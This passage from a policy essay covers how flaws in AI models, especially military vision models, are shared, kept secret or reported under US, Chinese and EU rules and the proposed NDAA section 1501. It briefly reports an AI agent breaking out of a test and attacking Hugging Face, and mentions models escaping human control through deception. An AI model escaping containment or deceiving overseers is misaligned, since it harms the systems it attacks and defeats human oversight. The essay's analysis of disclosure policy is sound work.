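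A could still report the snow problem, since antitrust law does not generally stop competitors from discussing safety. But its lawyers might spend weeks on that report, when they might approve one about a jailbreak in an afternoon. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies unsure about the act's coverage to look for other protection, such as contract terms with the exchange.

Companies recently lost another protection. The Department of Homeland Security used to convene industry through a council that shielded participants from some legal risks of speaking openly. The council's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks those liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

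### The exchanges that exist

On 14 January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which shares its initials with the 2015 act) published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. The playbook also covers what the agency does with the reports it receives (CISA, 2025). Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to it. It has one checklist for attacks in progress and another for new vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*. Two exercises helped shape the playbook, including one in San Francisco that simulated an AI security incident affecting financial companies.

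Participants told Axios that the exercises had built trust. A Cisco executive said that companies could look officials "in the eye" and understand how they would use the information. The playbook shows that companies and officials agreed on how to share information, but it is voluntary. It came out six days before a change of administration, when some senators wanted to abolish CISA. CISA does not appear to have published how many reports about AI it has received under the playbook.

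The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is an obvious example of what they might share. Governments are not parties to the agreement, and neither are most integrators, so a warning could reach all the largest developers without reaching Company B or the Pentagon. The forum does not appear to have published a list or count of the flaws members have shared.

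MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government, accepts reports from anyone through its AI Incident Sharing initiative, launched in October 2024 with more than a dozen companies. It removes identifying details and shares the data with a vetted community of contributors. MITRE also runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems with case studies. The catalogue is public evidence that MITRE collects and passes on such knowledge, but it does not show how much information is shared privately through the initiative.

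The US government's own exchange for AI has not opened, as far as is publicly known. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), which Homeland Security would set up with the Commerce Department's AI testing body and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was circulating among agencies and there was no timeline. He described "an ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

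The delay may partly reflect a disagreement about whether AI needs its own centre. Existing ISACs serve industries, and all of those industries use AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the exchange for the information technology industry, argued for using the existing centres. Andersen worried that AI companies would dislike the government's centre and build a parallel one. AI is also not among the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, which get free security services and tailored threat intelligence. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to add AI to the list and put CISA in charge, according to Johnson (2026), *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

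Without published results, Congress and the public can't tell whether these exchanges are active, because a confidential exchange that works well may leave no public trace. AI companies' recent conduct gives some reason to doubt that the exchanges are active. After OpenAI's agent broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of other breakouts. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the breakouts, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. The companies may have warned each other sooner in private.

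### What the president's June order adds

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and a way for the government to examine new models before release. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber director. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, spies on foreign communications and protects American military ones.

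The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it handles "software vulnerabilities". Its main purpose is to cope with the many ordinary bugs that AI models now find in other programs. A model's tendency to mislabel tankers would not qualify, though a bug in the software that runs the model presumably would. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse's subject as "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", which makes it easy to mistake for an exchange about flaws in AI.

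Gold Eagle checks reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. People who find flaws can report them to VINCE anonymously, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

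The White House (2026) said in its launch announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House also declined to name the companies involved. SC Media (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* that, at launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and that it cannot order a company to fix anything. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for Gold Eagle in the 2027 budget.

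Under the order, developers may also volunteer to give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order rules out a compulsory licence. Early access could help the military, because the Pentagon's 30-day adoption rule leaves it little time to examine new models after their release. But the hacking test does not measure how well a model performs other military tasks, such as recognising a truck.

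The administration may go further. On 12 November its AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. The task force's vice chair is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Suppliers may wonder how he would respond to an unwelcome report, but a standard that applied to all developers would keep those who report honestly from standing out.

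### When the government finds the flaw

Governments can also tell companies about flaws. In 2025 the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over a session in about half of attempts. The centre told OpenAI, which said it had fixed both within one business day.

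The government treated Anthropic much less gently in June 2026, when it responded to the alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 with an export control ban that it later lifted, as Gold recounts. In both cases, officials believed they had found a weakness in a commercial model, but the other case led to a quick repair. A developer that expects a ban has more reason to dispute a finding than to ask for details. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an AI threat fusion centre, where agencies would combine what they know about such threats.

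Neither case involved a flaw that the government wanted to exploit. Suppose instead that NSA engineers discover a painted pattern that hides vehicles from a popular vision model. American drones use the model, American companies use it to run warehouses, and a rival army has built it into its drones. Telling the developer would help protect the American users but might deprive the United States of a way to fool the rival.

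### How Washington decides whether to keep a vulnerability

The United States handles this dilemma in ordinary software through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests of the different agencies. Its latest public charter dates from November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on the board that makes the decisions: Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA acts as secretary.

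An agency that finds a vulnerability unknown to the public submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The other agencies have five working days to object. If any do, the agencies' specialists try to resolve the disagreement, and the board votes if they can't. When the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven working days. When the government keeps the vulnerability secret, it reviews the decision every year.

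The charter groups the board's criteria under four headings:

- **Defence.** How widely do people use the product, how likely is an enemy to find the flaw, and how many systems would remain unpatched a year after a repair came out?
- **Intelligence and operations.** How useful is the flaw against real targets, and does the government have another way to reach them?
- **Commerce.** What would happen to relations with industry if people learned that the government had known?
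- **International relations.** What would happen to relations with other countries?

The charter exempts some vulnerabilities from the usual review, either because an agreement with a foreign government or a company restricts what the United States can disclose or because they involve sensitive operations. The first exemption could matter for AI because, under Executive Order 14409, the government examines new models subject to nondisclosure requirements. Depending on the terms, a flaw that the NSA found during such an examination could fall outside the normal process. The developer might well hear about it anyway, since the order provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate".

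There are few published counts of the vulnerabilities that governments disclose. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. The rest could include the most dangerous ones, and the NSA did not say how long it had used the others before disclosing them. According to an official report published years later, the US government as a whole disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, ten of which it had also considered in earlier years. The unclassified report omits the number it kept, so readers cannot calculate the share it disclosed, which would be about 91 percent if it kept four and about 9 percent if it kept 400.

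### What EternalBlue shows

EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers, exploited the best-known vulnerability that the government kept secret. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools, and the agency reportedly warned Microsoft when it learned of the loss. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

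On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The NotPetya attack followed on 27 June, spreading through EternalBlue and other methods. It caused more than $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate.

It isn't public whether officials put EternalBlue through the equities process, which existed in an earlier form at the time, but the case is still relevant to the reasoning behind that process. A government that keeps a flaw secret tends to ask whether an enemy will find the same one, and the rediscovery rates described earlier help to estimate that. But EternalBlue leaked, so r in the earlier calculation (the chance that an enemy learns of the flaw although nobody shares it) has to include theft. The more useful a flaw is, the more people and computers handle the tool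 that exploits it, and the more chances there are for it to leak.

The NSA's warning did give Microsoft a month's head start, and the victims had not installed the patch, as supporters of the process can fairly point out. But an earlier warning would have given the victims years to install it.

### Flaws without a patch, and models that anyone can download

The NSA's late warning did some good because Microsoft could write a patch. If EternalBlue had been a pattern that fooled a vision model, the developer might have had only a partial repair to offer. When the board asked how many systems would remain unpatched, the answer might have been most of them. Without a full repair, disclosure is less useful, but a leak is more damaging because the victims can't protect themselves quickly. The annual review also helps less, since a flaw that was worth keeping and impossible to repair last year will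 probably still be both this year.

The charter gives the board options between full disclosure and silence. The board can circulate a mitigation without revealing the vulnerability, warn American and allied agencies in secret, or limit how the government uses the flaw. One such mitigation would be advice to check labels against a thermal image, which could also go to civilian users.

How a flaw gets fixed also depends on where the model runs. A developer can repair a closed model on its own servers for all customers at once, so telling the developer protects American users but also any rival who uses the service. If a closed model runs on a classified network, the Pentagon has to approve and install the new version. The developer of an open model can publish corrected weights, but nobody can recall the old copies. Each copy, and every product built from one, keeps the flaw until its owner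 replaces it.

A government also has more reason to keep quiet about a flaw in an open model than about one in Windows. The Pentagon can retrain its own copy of an open model and tell nobody, which would make its forces safer but leave the rival's drones and the warehouses vulnerable. With a closed product, the government usually needs the vendor's help to protect itself, which gives it a selfish reason to disclose. That reason is weaker for an open model, so someone on the board has to speak for civilian users. Commerce and Homeland Security are the most likely members to do so, but the others can outvote them.

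It is also uncertain whether the process covers flaws of this kind. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody could exploit or that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A hidden instruction easily fits this definition, and a painted pattern probably does too. But the charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features and the discovery that a product was designed without security, and an official could argue that many jailbreaks fall under one of these exclusions. The government does not appear to have said whether the board has considered a flaw in a machine-learning model.

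### Dangerous capabilities

A model can also be dangerous because it works well. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose an early warning system for models that could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically. They borrow the structure of coordinated disclosure:

1. A finder, such as the developer or an independent researcher, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability, ideally before the model's release.
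2. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside the government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator picks out the noteworthy reports and sends them to defenders, who would include working groups of agencies with a clear leader for each kind of risk.
4. The defenders analyse the capability and respond. Agencies can protect likely targets, the developer can restrict the model, and companies that rent out computing power can tighten security and keep records.
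5. The public learns of the capability later, after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

In one of their invented scenarios, a developer finds before release that a model is good at hacking, and the government and AI companies use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. Similarly, some developers have since held back their most advanced models so that partners could patch their own systems first, according to Gold. The pre-release access in Executive Order 14409 follows the same logic, although it is voluntary and deals only with hacking.

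People often discuss dangerous capabilities and flaws together, but they call for different responses.

| | Dangerous capability | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The model succeeds at something harmful | The model fails, or someone makes it fail |
| Who is mainly at risk | People whom a user of the model might attack | Users and the people their decisions affect |
| Who can reduce the harm | The developer, and the possible targets | The developer, the integrator and users |
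| Typical response | Restrict access and protect the targets | Repair the model or limit its use |

A jailbreak can involve both a flaw and a capability. If a prompt gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot, the failed safeguard is the flaw and the model's knowledge of weapons is the capability. Repairing the safeguard leaves that knowledge in the model, so another jailbreak may still extract it. The definition that O'Brien and colleagues use also includes a model's ability to escape human control through deception, which an army would regard as a flaw in its own system.

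The proposal would do little about the mislabelled heating-oil trucks, because mislabelling a truck is not really a capability. It also suggests that reports might cover a model's propensity to cause extreme harm, which is closer to the truck case. A coordinator could accept both kinds of report, but it would need different specialists for each, and it would probably handle urgent warnings about biological weapons first and reports of errors in snow last.

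O'Brien and colleagues also found that many of the experts they interviewed considered the existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. A company that fears punishment for not reporting may then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one that doubts its legal protection may report too little. The proposal was meant to improve on the compulsory reporting in a 2023 executive order, which Trump has since rescinded, on his first day back in office.

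### Compulsory reporting in China and Europe

Since 1 September 2021, China has required a company that learns of a software vulnerability in its product to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Those who find vulnerabilities generally may not publish them before a fix is available, and they may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

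The concern is that the state learns of a flaw before most users can protect themselves. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports to the ministry could reach bodies connected with China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese attacks that used previously unknown vulnerabilities. This evidence is circumstantial, since Chinese hackers were skilled before 2021 and might have found the same flaws on their own. But the state clearly wants the reports. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after the company did not promptly tell it about a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j, which an Alibaba engineer had reported to the program's developers.

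The concern applies to the United States too, because the NSA helps to run both Gold Eagle and the equities process and also breaks into foreign computers. The main differences from China are that American companies report voluntarily and that the 2015 act, while it remains in force, limits what agencies may do with reports made under it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower than the Chinese rule because it requires manufacturers to report only exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They report through a single platform to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix. More than 50 security specialists warned in a 2023 open letter that dozens of government bodies would learn of unrepaired vulnerabilities, and that intelligence services might misuse them. The final law lets the national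 team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries in exceptional cases.

The EU's AI Act covers failures without an attacker, but only serious ones.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rule | A security vulnerability in the company's product | 48 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours for the first warning |
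| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet fully in force) | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, less for a death or major disruption |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that causes harm such as a death, severe damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If the motorway operator's software miscounts fuel trucks, A does not have to report it, but the provider of a high-risk system would have to report a similar error that killed a driver.

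The AI Act, like the Cyber Resilience Act, exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This would exempt Company B's targeting aid but not the commercial model that A sells to the motorway operator. If criminals exploited a vulnerability in A's model, A would have to warn the European authorities within a day, but neither law would require it to tell the Pentagon.

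## Confidential reporting inside defence

No American rule clearly requires Company A to tell the Pentagon that its model mislabels snow-covered tankers, and a soldier who notices the wrong labels has no central office to report them to. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives proposed creating such an office. Its draft would require the Pentagon to draw on established programmes for reporting accidents and defects. Three American programmes show what such reporting can achieve and where it tends to fail.

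### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, opened a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had an obvious reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the handling of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

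1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
2. Analysts read it and may telephone her for details.
3. They remove everything that identifies her and send back the part of the form with her name on it. It carries a date stamp, so she can prove that she reported.
4. If the hazard looks serious, NASA alerts whoever can remove it, such as an airport or a manufacturer.
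5. The anonymous report can go into a public database, and NASA publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter.

The immunity is limited. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes, which the programme does not cover. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had a clean record for the past five years, and certain other conditions are met. The FAA can still record the violation.

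NASA has received about two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust the programme. It is harder to show that the reports prevented crashes. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but other changes may also explain this. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and aircraft and training improved too. NASA cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

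The programme would need changes to work for military AI. Pilots usually find out when they have descended too early, but an analyst who accepts a wrong label from an AI system may never learn of the mistake. NASA can also publish its lessons because hardly anyone wants to exploit a problem such as a confusing approach chart, whereas adversaries could exploit published flaws in military AI.

### Two inquiries into one crash

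After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force usually holds two inquiries. A safety board works first and tries to find the cause in time to prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses, including the contractors who built the equipment, that the Air Force will not make their statements public or use the statements to punish them. A second board then investigates for the public, the families and the courts. It gets the physical evidence and flight data from the first board but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview witnesses again.

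The Supreme Court protected this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984). An Air Force pilot was badly hurt when he ejected from a fighter, and sued the companies that made the ejection equipment. The companies asked for the confidential statements under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them.

The public inquiry can expose failures of the confidential channels. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan and killed eight people. The public report attributed the crash to a gearbox failure and the pilot's decision to keep flying despite warnings. It also found that the office in charge of the Osprey had done too little about gearbox risks and had not made sure that the services fully understood them. So the people who flew the aircraft lacked information that their own department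 had, even though the military had run confidential safety investigations for decades.

Accident statistics do not show how well the inquiries work. A national commission counted 224 deaths and 186 destroyed aircraft in American military aviation accidents from 2013 to 2020, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the safety boards. GAO found in 2018 that the services' safety centres did not collect consistent data, which makes it harder to spot causes shared by several services.

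The military could also hold paired inquiries into an AI system, one producing a frank account for the engineers and the other an account it can release to everyone else. But an accident board normally meets after a death or expensive damage. A wrong label that an analyst catches in time would not lead to a board, and an attack on a heating-oil truck that the crew meant to hit would more likely go to a different kind of investigation.

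### Contractors who warn each other about bad parts

The armed forces set up an exchange in 1959 so that missile contractors would not all pay for the same tests of the same parts. It grew into the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), in which American and Canadian agencies and companies share reports of defective and counterfeit parts. Only members can read the reports. A company that gets a bad batch of valves can warn every other member that buys the same valve.

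Since December 2019, a procurement rule has made some of this compulsory. Contractors covered by the rule must check GIDEP for reports about the parts they use. They must also file their own report within 60 days of learning that a part is counterfeit or probably counterfeit, or that a "common item" (one with several applications) has a serious defect.

The duty does not reach commercial products. Contracting officers leave the clause out when they buy under the rules for commercial products, and contractors do not pass it down to suppliers of such products. Company A's off-the-shelf model would therefore fall outside it. Company B's targeting aid might be covered if the Pentagon ordered it specially, but B would still have two ways out:

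- Apart from counterfeits, a contractor need not report a defective item that has gone to only one customer, and B's only customer is the Pentagon.
- A defect here means a failure to meet the contract's requirements, and B's contract may not mention snow.

The government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025, so these details may have changed. Both companies could still report voluntarily if they are members.

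The programme says its members have avoided more than $2 billion in costs since 1959, a figure that relies on members' estimates of what would have happened otherwise. GAO found that agencies and contractors filed 526 reports of suspected counterfeits from 2011 to 2015, and that contractors filed most of them. It recommended that the Pentagon standardise how much evidence a report needs and when to restrict a report to government readers. An AI programme would face both questions from the start.

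### What the House draft would require

The new proposal is section 1501 of a subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the annual bill that sets policy for the Pentagon. The section would add a permanent programme to the United States Code for reporting, tracking, analysing and repairing AI problems across the department, with one official in charge.

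The draft defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does one of four things:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades performance or reliability in real use or a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last item covers near misses, such as a wrong label that an analyst catches before anyone fires.

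A "covered AI vulnerability" is "an exploitable weakness, vulnerability, or systemic issue" that could, for example, materially affect a mission or create a safety risk. This is broader than the usual meaning of "vulnerability", because a systemic issue need not involve an attacker. Even if "exploitable" applies to all three nouns, as a lawyer might argue, the snow problem should qualify, because an enemy who knew of it could exploit it.

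The defence secretary would have to require "prompt reporting" of incidents and vulnerabilities to the official. The draft gives no deadline in hours or days and does not specify who has to report. The official would then sort each report into one of three levels.

| Level of response | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Department-wide | Any coordinated response the secretary thinks appropriate, a written plan of corrective action, and a check that the plan's mitigations are in place before the system stays in use |
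| Programme | Any coordinated response the secretary thinks appropriate |
| Local | Nothing specific |

The top level is surprisingly strict. As written, it could take a system out of use until someone has checked the mitigations, with no exception for combat. Commanders who depend on the system would have good reason to argue for a lower level, for which the draft does not require a written plan.

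Another clause calls for a way to get "timely access" to relevant logs, system data and model information. This may be the most useful part for learned models, because usually no single party has all the evidence about a flaw. But the draft does not specify who must hand over what, or what happens if a contract lets the supplier refuse. The House and Senate are also arguing with industry about data rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to sections in both bills that would presume the government has broad rights in the technical data contractors deliver. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's version is narrower.

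Under the draft, service members, civilian staff, contractors and "subcontractors at any tier" could report through a protected process. If someone made a report in good faith, the department could not penalise or retaliate against them "on the basis of that report alone". It would also have to protect secret and proprietary information in the reports. The draft does not guarantee that the reporter's name would be hidden.

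Each year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary would send the defence committees an unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed. It would give the number of reports at each level, the main trends, the corrective actions and any recommendations. The draft does not mention publication, but the 2011 law on posting the Pentagon's reports to Congress online would presumably apply. The removal of the test office's reports shows that the public cannot fully rely on that law.

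The section resembles the older programmes in some ways, but its reports would go to the reporter's own employer or customer.

| Programme | Who receives the report | How it protects the reporter | Who learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | Removes the name and limits penalties | Anyone |
| Air Force safety board | The Air Force | Keeps statements confidential and out of disciplinary cases | The military, while a second board informs the public |
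| GIDEP | The programme's staff and members | Offers little, apart from a liability shield for some reports of counterfeits | Members |
| Section 1501 | A Pentagon official | Bars penalties based on the report alone | Whoever the official decides to tell, and Congress in summary |

### Where the proposal stands

As of late November 2026, Section 1501 is not law. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not, and Congress has not agreed on a final defence bill.

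The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill, with the programme in it, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Bill Sponsor, a website that copies bills, lists the programme under the same title as section 1502 of the committee's version, though some clauses may have changed.

The full House passed the bill on 22 July, and MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the reporting programme among its contents. MeriTalk reports a vote of 219 to 206, while Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports 216 to 212. Both say the vote was mostly along party lines, and the Democrats' stated objection was to the war with Iran, not the reporting programme. Lee adds that the House arranged to attach a disputed voting bill before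 sending the defence bill to the Senate.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different bill by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June, as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, including "a centralized incident reporting repository", according to the committee's summary. The summary does not mention protection for people who report. Without that protection, the repository could end up with mostly incidents too visible to hide and few near misses.

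No AI section in Bill Sponsor's list for the Senate bill has the same title as the House programme. One section would require an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". If this means a list of the models and data inside a product, it would help an official find which systems contain A's model.

On 14 July a motion to begin debating the Senate's bill won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. LegiScan's *US SB4784* records another motion on 27 July to take up the bill. The committees have been trying to reconcile the two bills anyway. Senate committee member Tim Kaine said in November that he expected Congress to settle the defence policy bill and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of both as uncertain. The negotiators could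 keep the House programme, choose the Senate's repository, combine them or drop both. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets in January, both bills expire.

Another proposal is at an earlier stage. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, concerns contractors that supply frontier models. Its list of incidents includes stolen weights, poisoned data, backdoors and "materially concerning model behavior" that the company has not already disclosed. Before deploying a high-consequence system, the Pentagon would also have to document its known limitations and failure modes. It would have to keep logs and monitor the system afterwards. This would produce some of the records a reporting programme needs. But Company A would count as a covered contractor only if the defence secretary designated its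 vision model as a frontier model.

### What the law already requires

The fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, already has two sections on the security of military AI, 1512 and 1513. The House's 2027 draft uses the same section numbers for different subjects.

Section 1512 of the 2026 act gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security and governance. The policy must address threats such as tampering with models, hidden instructions in prompts, and jailbreaks. Section 1513 calls for a framework of security standards for companies that supply AI, covering risks such as poisoned data, stolen models and disloyal staff. The Pentagon is to write the framework into its contracts.

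The 180 days ended on 16 June 2026, and the Pentagon was also due to update Congress on the section 1513 framework by that date. It does not appear to have published the policy or the framework, so suppliers still have to guess what the new standards will require. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon met either deadline, since it could have issued an internal policy and briefed the committees in private.

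Both sections are mainly about attacks. A company could follow them perfectly and still sell a model that fails in snow.

The existing duty to report cyber incidents has the same gap. A standard clause in defence contracts requires a contractor to report within 72 hours any incident that affects a computer system holding sensitive defence information, or the contractor's ability to provide support the contract designates as operationally critical. The contractor must keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the Pentagon examine them on request. The clause does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf products.

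It defines a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks that compromises a system or its information, or may harm them. The table shows how differently the existing duties and the House draft would treat four events. It assumes B's contract includes both existing clauses.

| Event | 72-hour cyber duty | GIDEP duty | House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy B's sensitive test data | Yes | No | Possibly |
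| B finds a backdoor in A's model | Only if it came from a network attack | Probably not | Yes |
| The aid mislabels tankers in snow | No | Probably not | Yes |
| An analyst catches a wrong label before a strike | No | No | Yes, if it could have led to significant harm |

The cyber rules offer a precedent for protecting people who report. Under the Pentagon's procurement regulations, a reported incident is not "by itself" evidence that a contractor had inadequate security. Contractors have worked under this rule for years, and its wording resembles section 1501's "that report alone".

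### How the objections hold up

The law firm Wiley, which advises contractors, calls the draft's definitions "incredibly broad" in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) and notes that they cover "harms" the draft does not define. Wiley is right about the breadth, since a chatbot that gives a clerk a forbidden answer has arguably operated outside its approved limits. If one in a thousand of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users filed a report each month, the official would get about 43 reports a day, more than twice what the Pentagon's whole vulnerability disclosure programme was averaging by 2024.

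Narrowing the definition to attacks would exclude failures caused by snow, and narrowing it to actual harm would exclude near misses. The Pentagon could instead keep the definition and vary how much information each report requires. A clerk might fill in three lines about a bad chatbot answer, while a wrong label in a targeting system would require logs and a telephone call. The draft allows this, because it lets the official standardise reports without prescribing a form.

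Wiley also warns that the protection may be weaker than contractors hope. Suppose B reports the snow problem, the Pentagon confirms it in its own winter test, and an official then withholds a payment because of the test. B may not be protected, because the official did not act on the report alone. Pilots are better protected, since the FAA waives some penalties even when it learns of the violation independently.

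Complete immunity would go too far, however, because a supplier could sell a bad product and escape the consequences by reporting it. The Pentagon could copy the FAA's conditions instead. A supplier that reports an unintentional flaw within, say, ten days of discovering it would keep its contract while it repairs the product. It would still pay for the repair, and reporting would not excuse fraud.

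The protection also binds only the Defense Department. In the Anthropic dispute, the president ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. Section 1501 would not have stopped him, and it would not stop a civilian agency from dropping a supplier after hearing about a report. The promise not to retaliate does not bind private employers either. If A's manager dismissed the engineer for reporting, the engineer would have to rely on the separate law that protects contractors' employees.

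Wiley's third concern is that suppliers may hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if every weakness becomes reportable. The firm has contractors as clients and no data to support this prediction, but it is plausible. Prototypes are expected to fail, and a company that expects each failure to enter a central database may wait until the product looks better. The Pentagon would then learn of problems later, when they cost more to fix. It could reduce this risk by letting test teams record a prototype's ordinary failures locally and send the official only those that might also affect a system in use.

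Wiley's concern applies less to suppliers that depend on military contracts. A large company with commercial customers can keep an early model to itself, but one that sells only targeting software has to show the Pentagon something to win a contract.

Too few reports may be a bigger problem than too many. In 2012 health inspectors estimated that American hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not thought of the missed events as something to report. Soldiers may have the same difficulty with AI, since they can mistake the cause of a wrong label for bad weather or an ordinary error. They may also worry about their careers, and a statutory promise of protection will not reassure soldiers whose commanders dislike bad news.

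A rough calculation shows how much the reporting rate matters. Suppose the targeting aid mislabels 40 heating-oil trucks in one winter, and the official needs three reports before he suspects a pattern. If operators notice one error in five and report one in five of those they notice, each error has a 4 percent chance of producing a report, and the official has only about a 21 percent chance of getting at least three. If operators reported half of the errors they noticed, his chance would rise to about 78 percent. NASA's newsletter probably encourages reporting, because people can see that somebody reads what they send.

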